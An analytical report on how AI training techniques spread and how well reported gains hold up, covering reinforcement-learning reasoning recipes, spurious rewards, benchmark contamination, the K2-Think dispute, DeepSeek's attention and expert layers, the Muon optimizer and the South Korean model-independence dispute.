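The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but none of their three models clearly beat the model it was trained from when re-tested. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that most reinforcement learning on the small distilled model brought no meaningful improvement, with DeepScaleR as the one robust exception. In their main chart, they compare the gains with the spread of single runs, which is too strict a standard for averages of ten runs. STILL-3's six-point gain on the 2024 problems is more than twice the standard error of the difference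 between the two averages, so it is probably real for those 30 problems. The gain on the 2025 problems was less than a third as large.

Published scores based on repeated attempts were closer to the re-test results than single-attempt scores were. On the 2024 AIME, Oat-Zero scored 28.0% in the re-test, down from the 43.3% its developers reported. The SimpleRL-Zoo model built on the same base model scored 22.7%, close to its developers' 32-attempt average of 24.0% but far below their single-attempt score.

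Reinforcement learning improved base models much more than distilled ones. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the three methods tested on Qwen2.5-Math-7B raised its score from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4%. Alibaba's instruction-following version still scored higher, at 82.9%. Open-Reasoner-Zero was the exception, beating the corresponding Alibaba model on five of the six tests.

*K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in a larger model. Reinforcement learning raised the AIME 2024 score of Qwen2.5-32B by nearly 40 points, but by only about 5 when the team had first fine-tuned the model on long worked solutions. The fine-tuned model started from a much higher score, so it had less left to gain. The team also suspects that heavy fine-tuning makes a model less able to explore other ways of reasoning.

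Supervised fine-tuning gave steadier results across the two years, but this does not show that it is the better method in general. OpenThinker and s1.1 learned from answers written by R1, a far stronger model, while the reinforcement learning projects had no such teacher or started from a model that had already learned from one. Gains from fine-tuning also did not always carry over to tests the developers had not reported. OpenThinker2 easily beat OpenThinker on the AIME but scored 81.6% on MATH-500, compared with OpenThinker's 88.3%.

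The measured gain also depends on how many attempts a model gets at each problem. With one attempt per problem on the 2024 AIME, DeepScaleR beat its starting model by 9.0 points. With ten attempts, where one right answer was enough to count a problem as solved, the lead was 0.2 points. For s1.1, the lead grew from 5.7 points to 13.5. At least on this test, DeepScaleR's training mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, while learning from R1 let s1.1 solve new ones.

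### Random and wrong rewards

If reinforcement learning mainly brings out what a base model can already do, the reward might matter less than it seems. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme version of this idea. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO several times and changed what earned a reward. All the runs took their questions from the same dataset, but the run that rewarded wrong answers used only questions where the model's most common answer was wrong.

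| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 points |
| A wrong answer the model often gave | 24.1 points |
| Nothing (each answer had a 50% chance of a reward) | 21.4 points |
| Any answer placed in the requested box | 13.8 points |

Useless rewards nearly always failed to improve models from other families. Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute's OLMo stayed about level or got worse, and the OLMo models improved clearly only with correct rewards. The results also depended on the test. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, while correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 problems, which were written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5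 points.

Part of the MATH-500 gain reflects a low starting score. Shao and colleagues measured the untrained model at 49.4%, while Hochlehnert's team got 64.3% with settings tuned to the model. Training with random rewards raised the score to 70.8%, which is 21.4 points above the first baseline but only 6.5 above the second. Training with the format reward raised it to 63.2%, which is no gain over the second baseline. These comparisons are rough because the two teams tested under different conditions.

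Shao's team suggested that training brings out a useful habit from pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often works through a problem by writing Python code, although it cannot run the code. Before this training, the model wrote code in about 65% of its answers and got 60.9% of those right, against 28.0% of the rest. After training with any of the useless rewards, the share of answers with code rose to around 90% or more. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, written by one of the co-authors, attributes much of the effect to this shift.

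The shift to code seems to explain only part of the gain. If both kinds of answer had stayed as accurate as before, moving from 65% to 90% code would have raised the overall score from 49.4% to 57.6%, which accounts for 8 of the 21 points gained with random rewards. The rest must come from one or both kinds of answer becoming more accurate, perhaps simply because more final answers were in the expected form.

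### Contamination and a clean test

A team at Fudan University (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a simpler explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, that Qwen had been trained on the test problems. The team gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench problems from May 2025, after Qwen2.5's release, Qwen completed none word for word and answered 2% correctly.

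The same audit tested problems from AIME, the benchmark on which many rebuilds reported scores. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 20% of the 2024 problems from the first 60% of their text, but none of the 2025 problems. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B completed 13% of the 2024 problems. The audit did not include Qwen2.5-32B, the base model in ByteDance's rebuild, but the rebuild's AIME 2024 score could also reflect memorization.

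Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic expressions at random, so that no model could have seen them, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems with five or ten steps. Correct rewards steadily improved performance. Random rewards gave unstable results and slight gains at most, and rewarding inaccurate answers made performance collapse. They concluded that contamination was the main cause of the gains on MATH-500.

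The audit is strong evidence that Qwen2.5's training data included many of the test problems. The training experiment is weaker evidence that this caused the gains, because the clean problems also differed from MATH-500 in other ways. They were long calculations, whereas MATH-500 has varied problems stated in words. Their answers also had many decimals, so the team gave partial credit for close answers instead of the usual score of 0 or 1. Random rewards might fail on such a task even if memorization did not contribute to their success on MATH-500.

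### Later explanations

The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains from random rewards to clipping, GRPO's limit on the size of each update. Random rewards raise a token's probability about as often as they lower it, so the effects should roughly cancel. Clipping can upset this balance because its upper limit never restrains tokens that are already very likely, as happened in ByteDance's first run with plain GRPO. Those tokens therefore tend to become even more likely, which raises the model's score if its habits are good or it has memorised the answers.

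In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether clipping caused the gains by training the same Qwen model on random rewards with and without it. The score often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens. The comparison isolates clipping well, and it makes clipping unlikely to be the main cause of the gains.

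Chen's team thinks that what matters is how often the model is already right on the training questions. If n of a group's G answers are correct, random rewards cost the correct answers on average

n(G − n) ÷ G

of the credit they should have received. In a group of 16, the loss is 4 when eight answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But the loss is also 1.75 when only two are correct, so the formula alone does not favour strong models. The team adds a further argument that, in stronger models, less of the damage comes from rewarding wrong answers. This explains why random rewards harm strong models less, but it doesn't fully explain why they help.

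The experiments fit the idea better than the formula does. A Llama model distilled from R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, before training broke down, so the effect is not unique to Qwen. The result does not rule out contamination, though, because Chen and colleagues say both the original Llama model and R1 show signs of it on this test. They also cite Oertell and colleagues, who found no consistent benefit from random rewards and attributed the reported gains to flawed evaluation.

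Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for where a Qwen model retrieves memorised answers. They copied internal signals, one layer at a time, from a version trained on useless rewards into one without that training, and checked which layers restored the correct answers. The evidence pointed to layers 18 to 20. Strengthening or weakening particular neurons there raised or lowered scores on contaminated tests. Llama and OLMo showed no such pattern.

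That is good causal evidence that memory contributes to this model's gain. It cannot show how much, because the team counted every question that changed from wrong to right as leaked. Yan and colleagues also saw a small improvement on the clean LiveMathBench. The model improved on the same questions whichever reward they used, which they attributed to better formatting and abilities the model already had.

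Problems that no model could have memorised provide the best evidence that contamination is not the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic word problems and two saved versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and the other from early in midtraining, 5 billion tokens later. In 16 paired runs, both versions learned from the same stored answers with the same random rewards.

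| Which version wrote the answers | Average gain of earlier version | Average gain of later version |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

Because the answers and rewards were held fixed, the difference must come from the model being trained. This is a problem for Chen's account, which depends on how many of the sampled answers are correct. In another experiment, the team replaced the questions with random tokens. The score of a model from later in midtraining rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt still included the instruction to solve a maths problem, but never passed 23% without it. Mao and colleagues argue that training can bring out a skill the model already has once the prompt indicates which skill to use.

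The effect varies widely. In one set of eight runs with random rewards, four ended between 59% and 77.5%, and the average gain was 26.8 points. Across 12 versions from midtraining, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points. Maximum scores over many runs are therefore a poor guide to what a developer should expect. Testing on new problems also rules out memorised answers but not practice on similar problems, which midtraining may include.

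Contamination inflated Qwen2.5's results on MATH-500 and probably on the 2024 AIME, but it does not explain every gain from random rewards. Chen's experiment makes clipping an unlikely cause. The most convincing remaining explanation is that training brings out skills the model had already partly learned, though the exact mechanism is unsettled. None of these papers shows that correct rewards are unnecessary. On the new word problems, correct rewards raised the score of OLMo-2's end-of-pretraining checkpoint by an average of 79.5 points, compared with 4.3 for random rewards.

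Imperfect rewards are also very different from random ones. Plesner and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to write code while deliberately reversing the test results for some groups of answers. Reversing a fraction q of the groups leaves on average 1 − 2q of the original learning signal, which is 60% at q = 0.2 and zero at q = 0.5. Performance stayed within about one point of normal up to q = 0.2 and dropped substantially at q = 0.4. A laboratory that adopts the recipe can probably tolerate some errors in its answer checker, as long as the checker is right much more often than wrong.

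### The K2-Think case

In September 2025, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in the United Arab Emirates released K2-Think, a reasoning system with 32 billion parameters. Cheng and colleagues said it matched or surpassed much larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters. The team started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuned it on worked solutions from a public dataset, and then trained it with GRPO.

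Researchers at ETH Zurich soon disputed the claim. They reported that K2-Think's training data included about half of the problems in Omni-MATH-HARD, one of the four mathematics tests used to evaluate the model. They also objected that the comparison gave K2-Think help that its rivals did not get, put too much weight on that test, and ran some rivals below their best settings.

The K2-Think paper contains the figures needed to check two of these objections. For each question, an outside model wrote a plan, K2-Think wrote three answers, and another model chose the best, while each rival gave only one answer. The headline average also counts every question equally, and 173 of the 263 questions come from Omni-MATH-HARD. The other 90 come from the 2024 and 2025 AIME and a Harvard–MIT competition.

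| System | Average over all four tests | Average without Omni-MATH-HARD |
|---|---|---|
| K2-Think with planning and three answers | 68.0% | 81.9% |
| K2-Think model alone | 63.6% | 76.8% |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron 32B | 65.8% | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 64.4% | 86.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67.2% | 85.4% |

Without planning and choosing among several answers, K2-Think falls behind all three rivals on both averages. The full system still trails the two larger models by about 4 points when the disputed test is excluded. These techniques are legitimate, and Cheng and colleagues report their effect, but a fair comparison would have given the rivals the same help. The claim that K2-Think matches much larger models therefore depends mainly on the test that ETH Zurich said was contaminated.

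The rivals' scores are also uncertain. The K2-Think team measured the original R1 at 74.4% on the 2024 AIME, about 5 points below DeepSeek's own figure. Differences in testing could explain a gap that small, but it is larger than K2-Think's lead over either of the bigger models in the headline average.

The university released a successor in January 2026. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) describes it as the university's first "fully sovereign" reasoning model, built on its own base model instead of Qwen. The new model does not settle the dispute about the old one, but it removes the dependence on Qwen, whose training data outsiders cannot inspect.

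K2-Think is still a case of diffusion, because a laboratory in the Gulf used a Chinese base model, a Chinese algorithm and public data to build a strong 32-billion-parameter reasoning model within eight months of R1's release. But the re-analysis undermines the claim that the model had caught up with systems many times its size.

### How weak results spread

Small tests produce false gains by luck. A single run of DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model varies by about 1.4 problems on the AIME, so the difference between two runs varies by about 2. If 20 groups each tested a worthless method once against one run of that model, about two of them would see a gain of three problems (10 points) or more, and those two would have the most reason to publish.

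More groups and more runs would eventually expose a lucky result, but not a fault in a shared base model. If 20 groups all start from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and test on MATH-500, contamination can raise all their scores, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

Shao and colleagues tried two published techniques on ten models. Both techniques need very little correct data. One rewards the model for agreeing with its own most common answer to each test question, and the other trains on a single example. Both worked consistently on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, brought no gain on Llama or OLMo. The original results gave no reason to expect this difference, so they can mislead people who adopt the methods for other models.

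Laboratories that train their own base models, such as Mistral in France or LG in South Korea, face the greatest risk from such results. They cannot assume that a method developed on Qwen will suit their models, and testing it takes computing power. A model's current score is a poor guide to how much training will improve it. Two versions of OLMo-2 both started at 3.5% on Mao's word problems, but after the same training with correct rewards, their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%.

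Techniques can also fail to transfer between two models built on the same base. Several groups had reported success with limiting answer length early in reinforcement learning and raising the limit later. When the K2-Think team tried this on its fine-tuned Qwen model, cutting the limit from 32,000 tokens to 16,000 hurt performance, and restoring it did not return the model to its original score. The fine-tuning had taught the model to write long solutions, which the shorter limit cut off.

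The recipe's core has passed harder tests than most of its refinements. SimpleRL-Zoo applied plain GRPO to ten base models from several families, though the gains varied widely, and Mistral got a large gain on one of its own base models. Before adopting a refinement, a developer can check it with little compute by trying it on its own base model, testing on problems newer than the training data, and including a run with random rewards. If the model improves almost as much with random rewards, the refinement accounts for little of the gain.

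## Tracing techniques through reports and released models

A developer that adopts a technique often leaves a record of it. The technical report may name the technique, the configuration file that comes with the weights lists the model's dimensions, and the released code shows how the parts fit together. To trace a technique's spread, researchers find the earliest paper that describes it and then look for it in the records of later models. This method works well for architecture, because nobody can run a downloaded model without knowing its design, but much less well for data and training settings, which developers can leave out.

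### Early studies of adoption

Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, used this method for Epoch AI to compare companies' influence on language models. They began with a published survey of such models and kept 26 innovations that came at least partly from a company. They followed citations from the survey and the models' own papers, and treated the earliest paper they found introducing each innovation as its origin. They checked the papers on the ten largest publicly documented models of June 2023, three of them Chinese, for evidence that the developers had used each innovation.

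Google's 14 innovations appear 55 times across the ten models, OpenAI's five appear 19 times, and Meta's three appear 13 times. The study counted DeepMind separately from Google. Google's PaLM is one of the ten models, so the totals seem to include companies' use of their own innovations and therefore to overstate how much techniques spread between organisations.

Small choices also affect the ranking. Meta would have ranked above OpenAI if the list had left out one debatable entry, the practice of putting examples in a prompt. The origin of a technique was sometimes unclear too. Cottier and colleagues traced one way of stabilising training to a 2018 paper, but the developers of a model that used it cited GPT-2 and BERT. Cottier's team left out restarting a training run from a saved version when errors spike, because they suspected that many developers did this without reporting it.

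An earlier study, *AI Marker-based Large-scale AI Literature Mining* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, 2020), measured how methods spread between countries. It used software to extract the names of methods from 122,446 AI papers published between 2005 and 2019, and traced each method to the paper most often cited for it. In hand checks, 92.5% to 98% of these origins were right. For each pair of countries, the study gave one point for every paper in the second country that cited a method from the first in its experiments, and half a point for a citation in its description of methods.

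Between 2005 and 2009, the largest flows came from the United States, France and the United Kingdom. By 2015–2019, the flow from China to the United States ranked fourth, and no flow from France remained in the top ten. The scores add up papers without adjusting for a country's total output, so part of China's rise reflects more Chinese research. Researchers can also include a method in an experiment only to try to outperform it, so its appearance doesn't always mean they adopted it.

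Patents also show movement in both directions. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that inventors in the two countries continued to cite each other's work, with Chinese inventors relying more on American work than the reverse. However, patents contain little detail about training recipes, and these data end in 2023.

### What shared code can show

Code gives a more direct view of released models. Türkoğlu examined the Hugging Face transformers library, a widely used collection of code for running open models. In 39 of the 48 language-model architectures added in 2025, at least two of the three core parts came from another model's code, compared with two of 15 in 2023. Llama was the most common source, with 80 parts used in 47 architectures. DeepSeek-V3 came second with 13, followed by a Qwen3 model with 12 and Mistral with 10.

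Part of this increase arose because the library's maintainers began, around 2024, to write new models as edits of existing ones. A shared part may therefore mean only that reusing the code was convenient for the programmer, not that the model's designers borrowed the idea. The edits are sometimes small. In this code, Qwen3's attention differs from Llama's by two added lines and two changed ones, plus an optional feature that is off by default. The added lines rescale two of the quantities that attention compares, which helps to keep training stable. Alibaba's report credits the paper that introduced this idea, and Türkoğlu found that all seven reports checked for attribution credited their sources.

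Adoption also does not prove that a technique works. The 40 reports in the same study contained 73 claims about new architecture or training methods. Only 19 of those claims came with a controlled comparison, in which the developer tested the model with and without the change.

### DeepSeek's attention and expert layers

Two parts of DeepSeek's architecture have spread widely. The first, multi-head latent attention (MLA), saves memory. As a model generates text, its attention layers compare each new token with all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, the software stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. These take up more memory as the text grows, which limits how many long conversations a chip can handle at once.

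DeepSeek introduced MLA with DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024. For each token, the model compresses its internal representation h into a short vector c and stores that instead. It can then recover the keys and values for each attention head (one of many comparisons running side by side):

c = W h, k = Wₖ c, v = Wᵥ c

Here W, Wₖ and Wᵥ are matrices that the model learns in training. In DeepSeek-V3, c has 512 numbers, and a separate key for the token's position adds 64, for 576 per layer. Ordinary attention with the same 128 heads would store a key and a value of 128 numbers each for every head, or 32,768 per layer. Over 61 layers, at two bytes per number, a text of 128,000 tokens takes about 9 gigabytes with MLA and about 512 without it.

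Most rivals, however, had replaced ordinary attention with grouped-query attention, a Google method in which several heads share the same keys and values. With eight groups of this size, a layer stores 2,048 numbers per token, so MLA's saving over grouped-query attention is roughly fourfold, rather than the 57-fold in the first comparison.

The second part, the fine-grained mixture-of-experts layer, reduces computation. It divides part of each layer into many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion, or 5.5%, for each token, though it still needs enough memory for all 671 billion. Google researchers published sparse expert layers in 2017. DeepSeek's version used more and smaller experts, plus a shared expert that processes every token. Smaller experts give the router more choice for the same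 amount of computation. Picking 2 experts from 16 allows 120 combinations, while cutting each expert into four and picking 8 from 64 allows about 4.4 billion.

Sebastian Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compares the architectures of a dozen or so recent models and provides most of the evidence for how techniques spread after DeepSeek.

| Model | Developer | Release | What it shares with DeepSeek |
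|---|---|---|---|
| Moonlight | Moonshot, China | February 2025 | The whole V3 architecture, at 16 billion parameters |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot, China | July 2025 | The V3 architecture, scaled up to a trillion parameters |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral, France | December 2025 | The V3 architecture, with coarser experts |
| Trinity Large | Arcee AI, United States | January 2026 | Expert layers, also coarser, but not MLA |
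| GLM-5 | Z.ai, China | February 2026 | MLA and DeepSeek's later sparse attention |
| Ling 2.5 | Ant Group, China | February 2026 | MLA, combined with a cheaper form of attention |
| Sarvam 105B | Sarvam, India | March 2026 | MLA |

Moonshot released a model with MLA nine months after DeepSeek-V2, Mistral after 19 months and Sarvam after 22. The intervals are two, 12 and 15 months when counted from DeepSeek-V3, which showed in December 2024 that the design worked in a leading model. Other developers may have used MLA earlier, and all of these companies must have chosen their designs some time before release.

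DeepSeek had published its papers and weights, so the later adopters were not waiting for information. Z.ai released GLM-4.7 without MLA in December 2025 and GLM-5 with it two months later. Sarvam used MLA in its 105-billion-parameter model but grouped-query attention in the 30-billion-parameter model it released on the same day. Raschka points out that MLA is harder to implement, and its savings matter more for large models and long texts. The timing of adoption therefore seems to depend more on when MLA became worthwhile for each developer than on how fast the idea spread.

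Compatibility may also have encouraged adoption. Moonshot AI's *Moonlight 16B A3B*, the notes released with Moonlight's weights, says that existing software for running models already supports the DeepSeek-V3 architecture, which makes Moonlight easy to deploy. A developer that copies a popular design gets this support without extra work, which is a reason to choose it even if another design would work equally well.

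There is little evidence that MLA improves a model's answers, as opposed to its memory use. Raschka knows of no like-for-like test more recent than the one in DeepSeek's own 2024 paper. Several strong models of early 2026 don't use MLA. MiniMax kept plain grouped-query attention in M2.5, and Alibaba replaced most of the attention layers in Qwen3.5 with a different mechanism. Raschka suspects that data and training methods explain most of the differences in quality between these models. If so, architecture is probably not the most important part of a recipe, although it is the easiest to trace.

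### Muon, from a speed competition to trillion-parameter models

An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. For years nearly every large language model used AdamW, which adjusts each weight separately. It keeps a running average, m, of the weight's gradient (the direction and size of change that would reduce the error) and another, v, of the gradient's square. It then changes the weight in proportion to m ÷ √v.

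Muon treats a whole matrix of weights together. A proposed change to a matrix usually has a few strong directions and many weak ones. Muon makes them all about equally strong, on the theory that the weak directions also carry something worth learning. It first scales the matrix X so that no direction has a strength above 1, and then repeats this step five times:

X → 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

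Each step changes a direction's strength from s to 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. Over five steps, a direction that starts at 0.01 goes to 0.034, 0.118, 0.400, 1.093 and finally 0.70. One that starts at 1, a hundred times stronger, also ends at about 0.70.

Muon came out of a public competition in the United States to train a small model as fast as possible. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the competition began with code that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, published in early 2024. That code took the equivalent of 45 minutes on eight H100 chips to train a 124-million-parameter model to a set error level. Competitors had cut the time to about three minutes by January 2025. Keller Jordan, Muon's main developer, used it in October 2024 to set a record that was 35% faster than the previous one. The next 12 records, set by seven researchers,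 also used Muon.

Jordan considered this better evidence than a paper, because a competitor who found settings that made AdamW just as good could have switched back and taken the record. This guards well against a weak baseline, but only for a small model and a very short run. Jordan listed as an open question whether Muon would work for models with more than 20 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training data.

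Moonshot went a long way towards an answer about four months later. It used Muon to train Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model, on 5.7 trillion tokens. Moonshot AI's *Moonlight 16B A3B* identifies two changes that made this possible. The first was weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. The second corrected the size of the updates. After Muon's treatment, the typical entry in an m × n matrix has a size of about 1 ÷ √max(m, n), so larger matrices get smaller changes. Moonshot multiplied each update by

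ρ × √max(m, n)

with ρ = 0.2, so that the typical entry is 0.2 in every matrix, roughly as with AdamW.

Nine months after Jordan's record, Moonshot trained Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, using a Muon variant called MuonClip. Z.ai also adopted Muon for GLM-4.5 in 2025, and *Gram Newton-Schulz*, which presents a faster way to run Muon, lists GLM-5 among its users. *MeqMuon* (2026) reports that ρ is 0.2 in Moonlight and Kimi K2 and 0.18 in DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek thus adopted the optimizer that Moonshot had scaled, after Moonshot had built its models on DeepSeek's architecture. The slightly different value suggests that DeepSeek did its own tuning.

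### Why the speed-ups shrink

Moonshot reported that Muon was about twice as efficient as AdamW, needing 52% of the computing for the same result. Independent tests have found much smaller gains. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon needed 10–15% fewer tokens, a speed-up of 1.11 to 1.18 times. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven optimizers and found that Muon's speed-up fell from as much as 1.4 times for models with 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion.

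The researchers, based at Stanford, define the speed-up as

data AdamW needs to reach a given error ÷ data the new optimizer needs

A badly tuned AdamW baseline needs more data than it should, which inflates the speed-up reported for a new optimizer. Wen and colleagues took the GPT-3 settings that many optimizer papers use as their baseline and changed only the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. This made AdamW up to twice as fast for a 100-million-parameter model. If a new optimizer is 1.1 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, but the baseline needs 1.8 times as much data as a well-tuned one, the reported speed-up will be about 2.

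To avoid this, the team tuned every optimizer separately. They changed one setting at a time, kept the change if it lowered the error by more than 0.003, and repeated this until nothing helped. Giving every optimizer the same settings would have been unfair, because even similar optimizers can need very different values. For example, AdamW worked best with a weight decay of about 0.1, and Lion with about 0.6. The team also compared models only at the end of training, because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and the leading optimizer can change as they do.

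Muon's ranking also depended on the amount of training data. DeepMind's Chinchilla study put the most efficient amount at about 20 tokens per parameter, and Moonshot's comparison stayed near that level. Muon did best at that level, but two other optimizers, Soap and Kron, overtook it with eight times as much data. Many companies train on far more data than the Chinchilla amount to get a better model of the same size. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon's lower error brought no clear gain on ordinary benchmarks. Models trained on eight times the Chinchilla amount averaged 67.0% with Muon and 67.2% with AdamW.

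Other tests gave partly different results, usually because they used different conditions. A study by Semenov and colleagues ranked Muon below two other optimizers, one of which, Mars, had lost to Muon in the Stanford tests. Wen's team at Stanford thinks the main reason is batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. Semenov's group did its most careful tuning with batches of at most 0.1 million tokens, while Wen's team never went below 0.4 million.

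Comparisons on equal data also leave out differences in training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares Muon and AdamW in paired runs from the same starting weights. Muon won every main comparison on equal data, but AdamW was ahead on language models when measured by actual training time, because the standard Muon code took up more than half of that time. Jordan had estimated Muon's extra arithmetic at less than 1% for typical runs. Large companies can get closer to that estimate with better software and larger batches, but a university group using the standard code may well lose time by switching to Muon.

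The evidence on whether Muon is easy to tune is mixed. In the paired runs, a developer who tried only one randomly chosen configuration would expect a penalty of 13.7% with Muon and 7.5% with AdamW. However, Wen's team found that as models grew, only the learning rate needed retuning with Muon, compared with four settings with AdamW. Muon may therefore suit a company that can test carefully on small models before one very large run.

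All of these tests used models far smaller than Kimi K2. Wen's team predicted from its smaller runs that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. A follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), again found ordinary Muon about 10% ahead of AdamW at 1.2 billion. But a modified version that holds the magnitude of each weight matrix fixed kept an advantage of 20–30%. It also beat AdamW in an 8-billion-parameter run, though with settings chosen by hand. Developers may therefore be able to fix the decline in Muon's advantage at larger sizes.

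A speed-up of 1.1 still saves about 9% of a pretraining run, which is worth having when the run costs millions of dollars. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek's decisions to use Muon are good evidence that it works at very large scale, but they would make sense even if the gain were far smaller than twofold.

### Reusing whole models

Developers can also reuse a model's weights, and Qwen is the most important case. Alibaba said in April 2025 that developers had made more than 100,000 models from the Qwen family. Its range of sizes helps explain this, since Qwen3 alone runs from 0.6 billion parameters, small enough for a laptop, to 235 billion. Many of the projects in earlier sections were built on Qwen models, including Open-R1, ByteDance's rebuild of the R1 recipe, and the first version of K2-Think, from the United Arab Emirates.

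Such counts are rough because they rely largely on the people who upload models to Hugging Face to name the base model, and they include compressed copies and minor variants alongside serious new work. They also measure the reuse of weights rather than the spread of an architecture. Qwen3 has nearly the same design as Llama, but Alibaba trained its own weights. K2-Think started from Qwen's weights, so its developers benefited from Alibaba's pretraining without learning how to repeat it. They also inherited the effects of whatever was in Alibaba's training data, including any test questions.

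### The South Korean dispute

South Korea made this distinction a condition of public support. In 2025 its government chose five teams to build national AI models: LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. It expected them to develop the models independently. In January 2026 critics accused three of the teams of relying on Chinese work.

Ko Suk-hyun, head of the Korean company Sionic AI, alleged that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air. The main evidence was that the two models' normalisation weights, a tiny set of numbers that rescale the signals between layers, had a similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means a perfect match in direction. Upstage replied that it had trained the model from scratch and showed its training logs and intermediate versions at a public session. It also argued that unrelated models have similar normalisation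 weights, and Ko later apologised.

Upstage's statistical argument is sound. Ko used cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two lists of numbers. If two unrelated lists have the same mean μ and the same standard deviation σ, their cosine similarity is about

μ² ÷ (μ² + σ²)

Normalisation weights usually start at 1 and often stay positive and fairly close together. If their standard deviation is a tenth of their mean, two unrelated models will score 1 ÷ 1.01, or about 0.99. The large matrices that hold most of a model's knowledge have values spread around zero, so two unrelated matrices score close to 0, and a score of 0.99 between them would be strong evidence of copying.

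Naver Cloud, by contrast, acknowledged that one of its models used an image-processing component with weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver said it had chosen a proven standard component for compatibility and had developed the core language model itself. Critics also pointed to similarities between SK Telecom's A.X K1 and DeepSeek's code. SK Telecom replied that this code only ran the finished model and that the company had trained the weights from scratch.

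On 15 January the science ministry kept LG, SK Telecom and Upstage in the programme. It dropped NC AI because of its scores and Naver Cloud because its model did not meet the independence requirement. The ministry explained that teams could use open designs but had to train the weights from scratch. Under that rule, a Korean model can use DeepSeek's architecture and still count as independent, unless it borrows even a small component that was already trained. This is a reasonable test of whether a team can train a model, but it does not show where the team's ideas came from.

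### Silent adoption and independent invention

Closed laboratories are the largest gap in this evidence. Cottier and colleagues had to leave out GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 because their developers had not disclosed enough, and companies have generally become more secretive since. OpenAI, Anthropic or Google could have been using MLA or Muon for years without any public record of it. The only American company in the table of DeepSeek's followers is a start-up that adopted the expert layers. This may reflect which American companies publish their designs more than which ones learned from DeepSeek.

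The documentation of open models is also incomplete. Of the 171 language-model architectures in the library that Türkoğlu studied, 80 had no link to a paper in their documentation. Many recent improvements in the speed competition appear only in its code repository, so a search of papers would miss them or date them too late.

Looking for the earliest paper can also give the wrong origin. Researchers proposed optimizers similar to Muon in 2015 and 2022. The 2022 version applied the steps in a different order and performed worse than a well-tuned older method, and few people noticed it. A search for the first publication would trace Kimi K2's optimizer to one of these papers, but the technique reached Kimi K2 through Jordan's public code and Moonshot's tests.

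Two capable teams may find the same good idea independently, as DeepSeek and Moonshot did with much of their reasoning recipes, so similarity alone is weak evidence that one team learned from the other. Shared arbitrary details are stronger evidence. Two teams are unlikely to choose the Muon optimizer's coefficients of 3.4445, −4.7750 and 2.0315 independently, because many other sets would work. Shared mistakes, such as the length bias in five open-source versions of PPO, are useful evidence for the same reason.

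## Records of disclosure and of researchers' careers

Papers and code show how a technique spread only when developers publish them, and several leading laboratories now publish very little. Other records provide some of the missing information. Transparency audits count what each company discloses about its models. Publication databases and court files give some idea of where researchers have worked and, occasionally, what they took with them when they left.

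### What companies disclose

The best-known audit is an annual index run by researchers at Stanford and other American universities. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the inputs to a model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model and its release; and 36 cover what happens after release. Two team members scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the team compiled reports on the other six from public documents.

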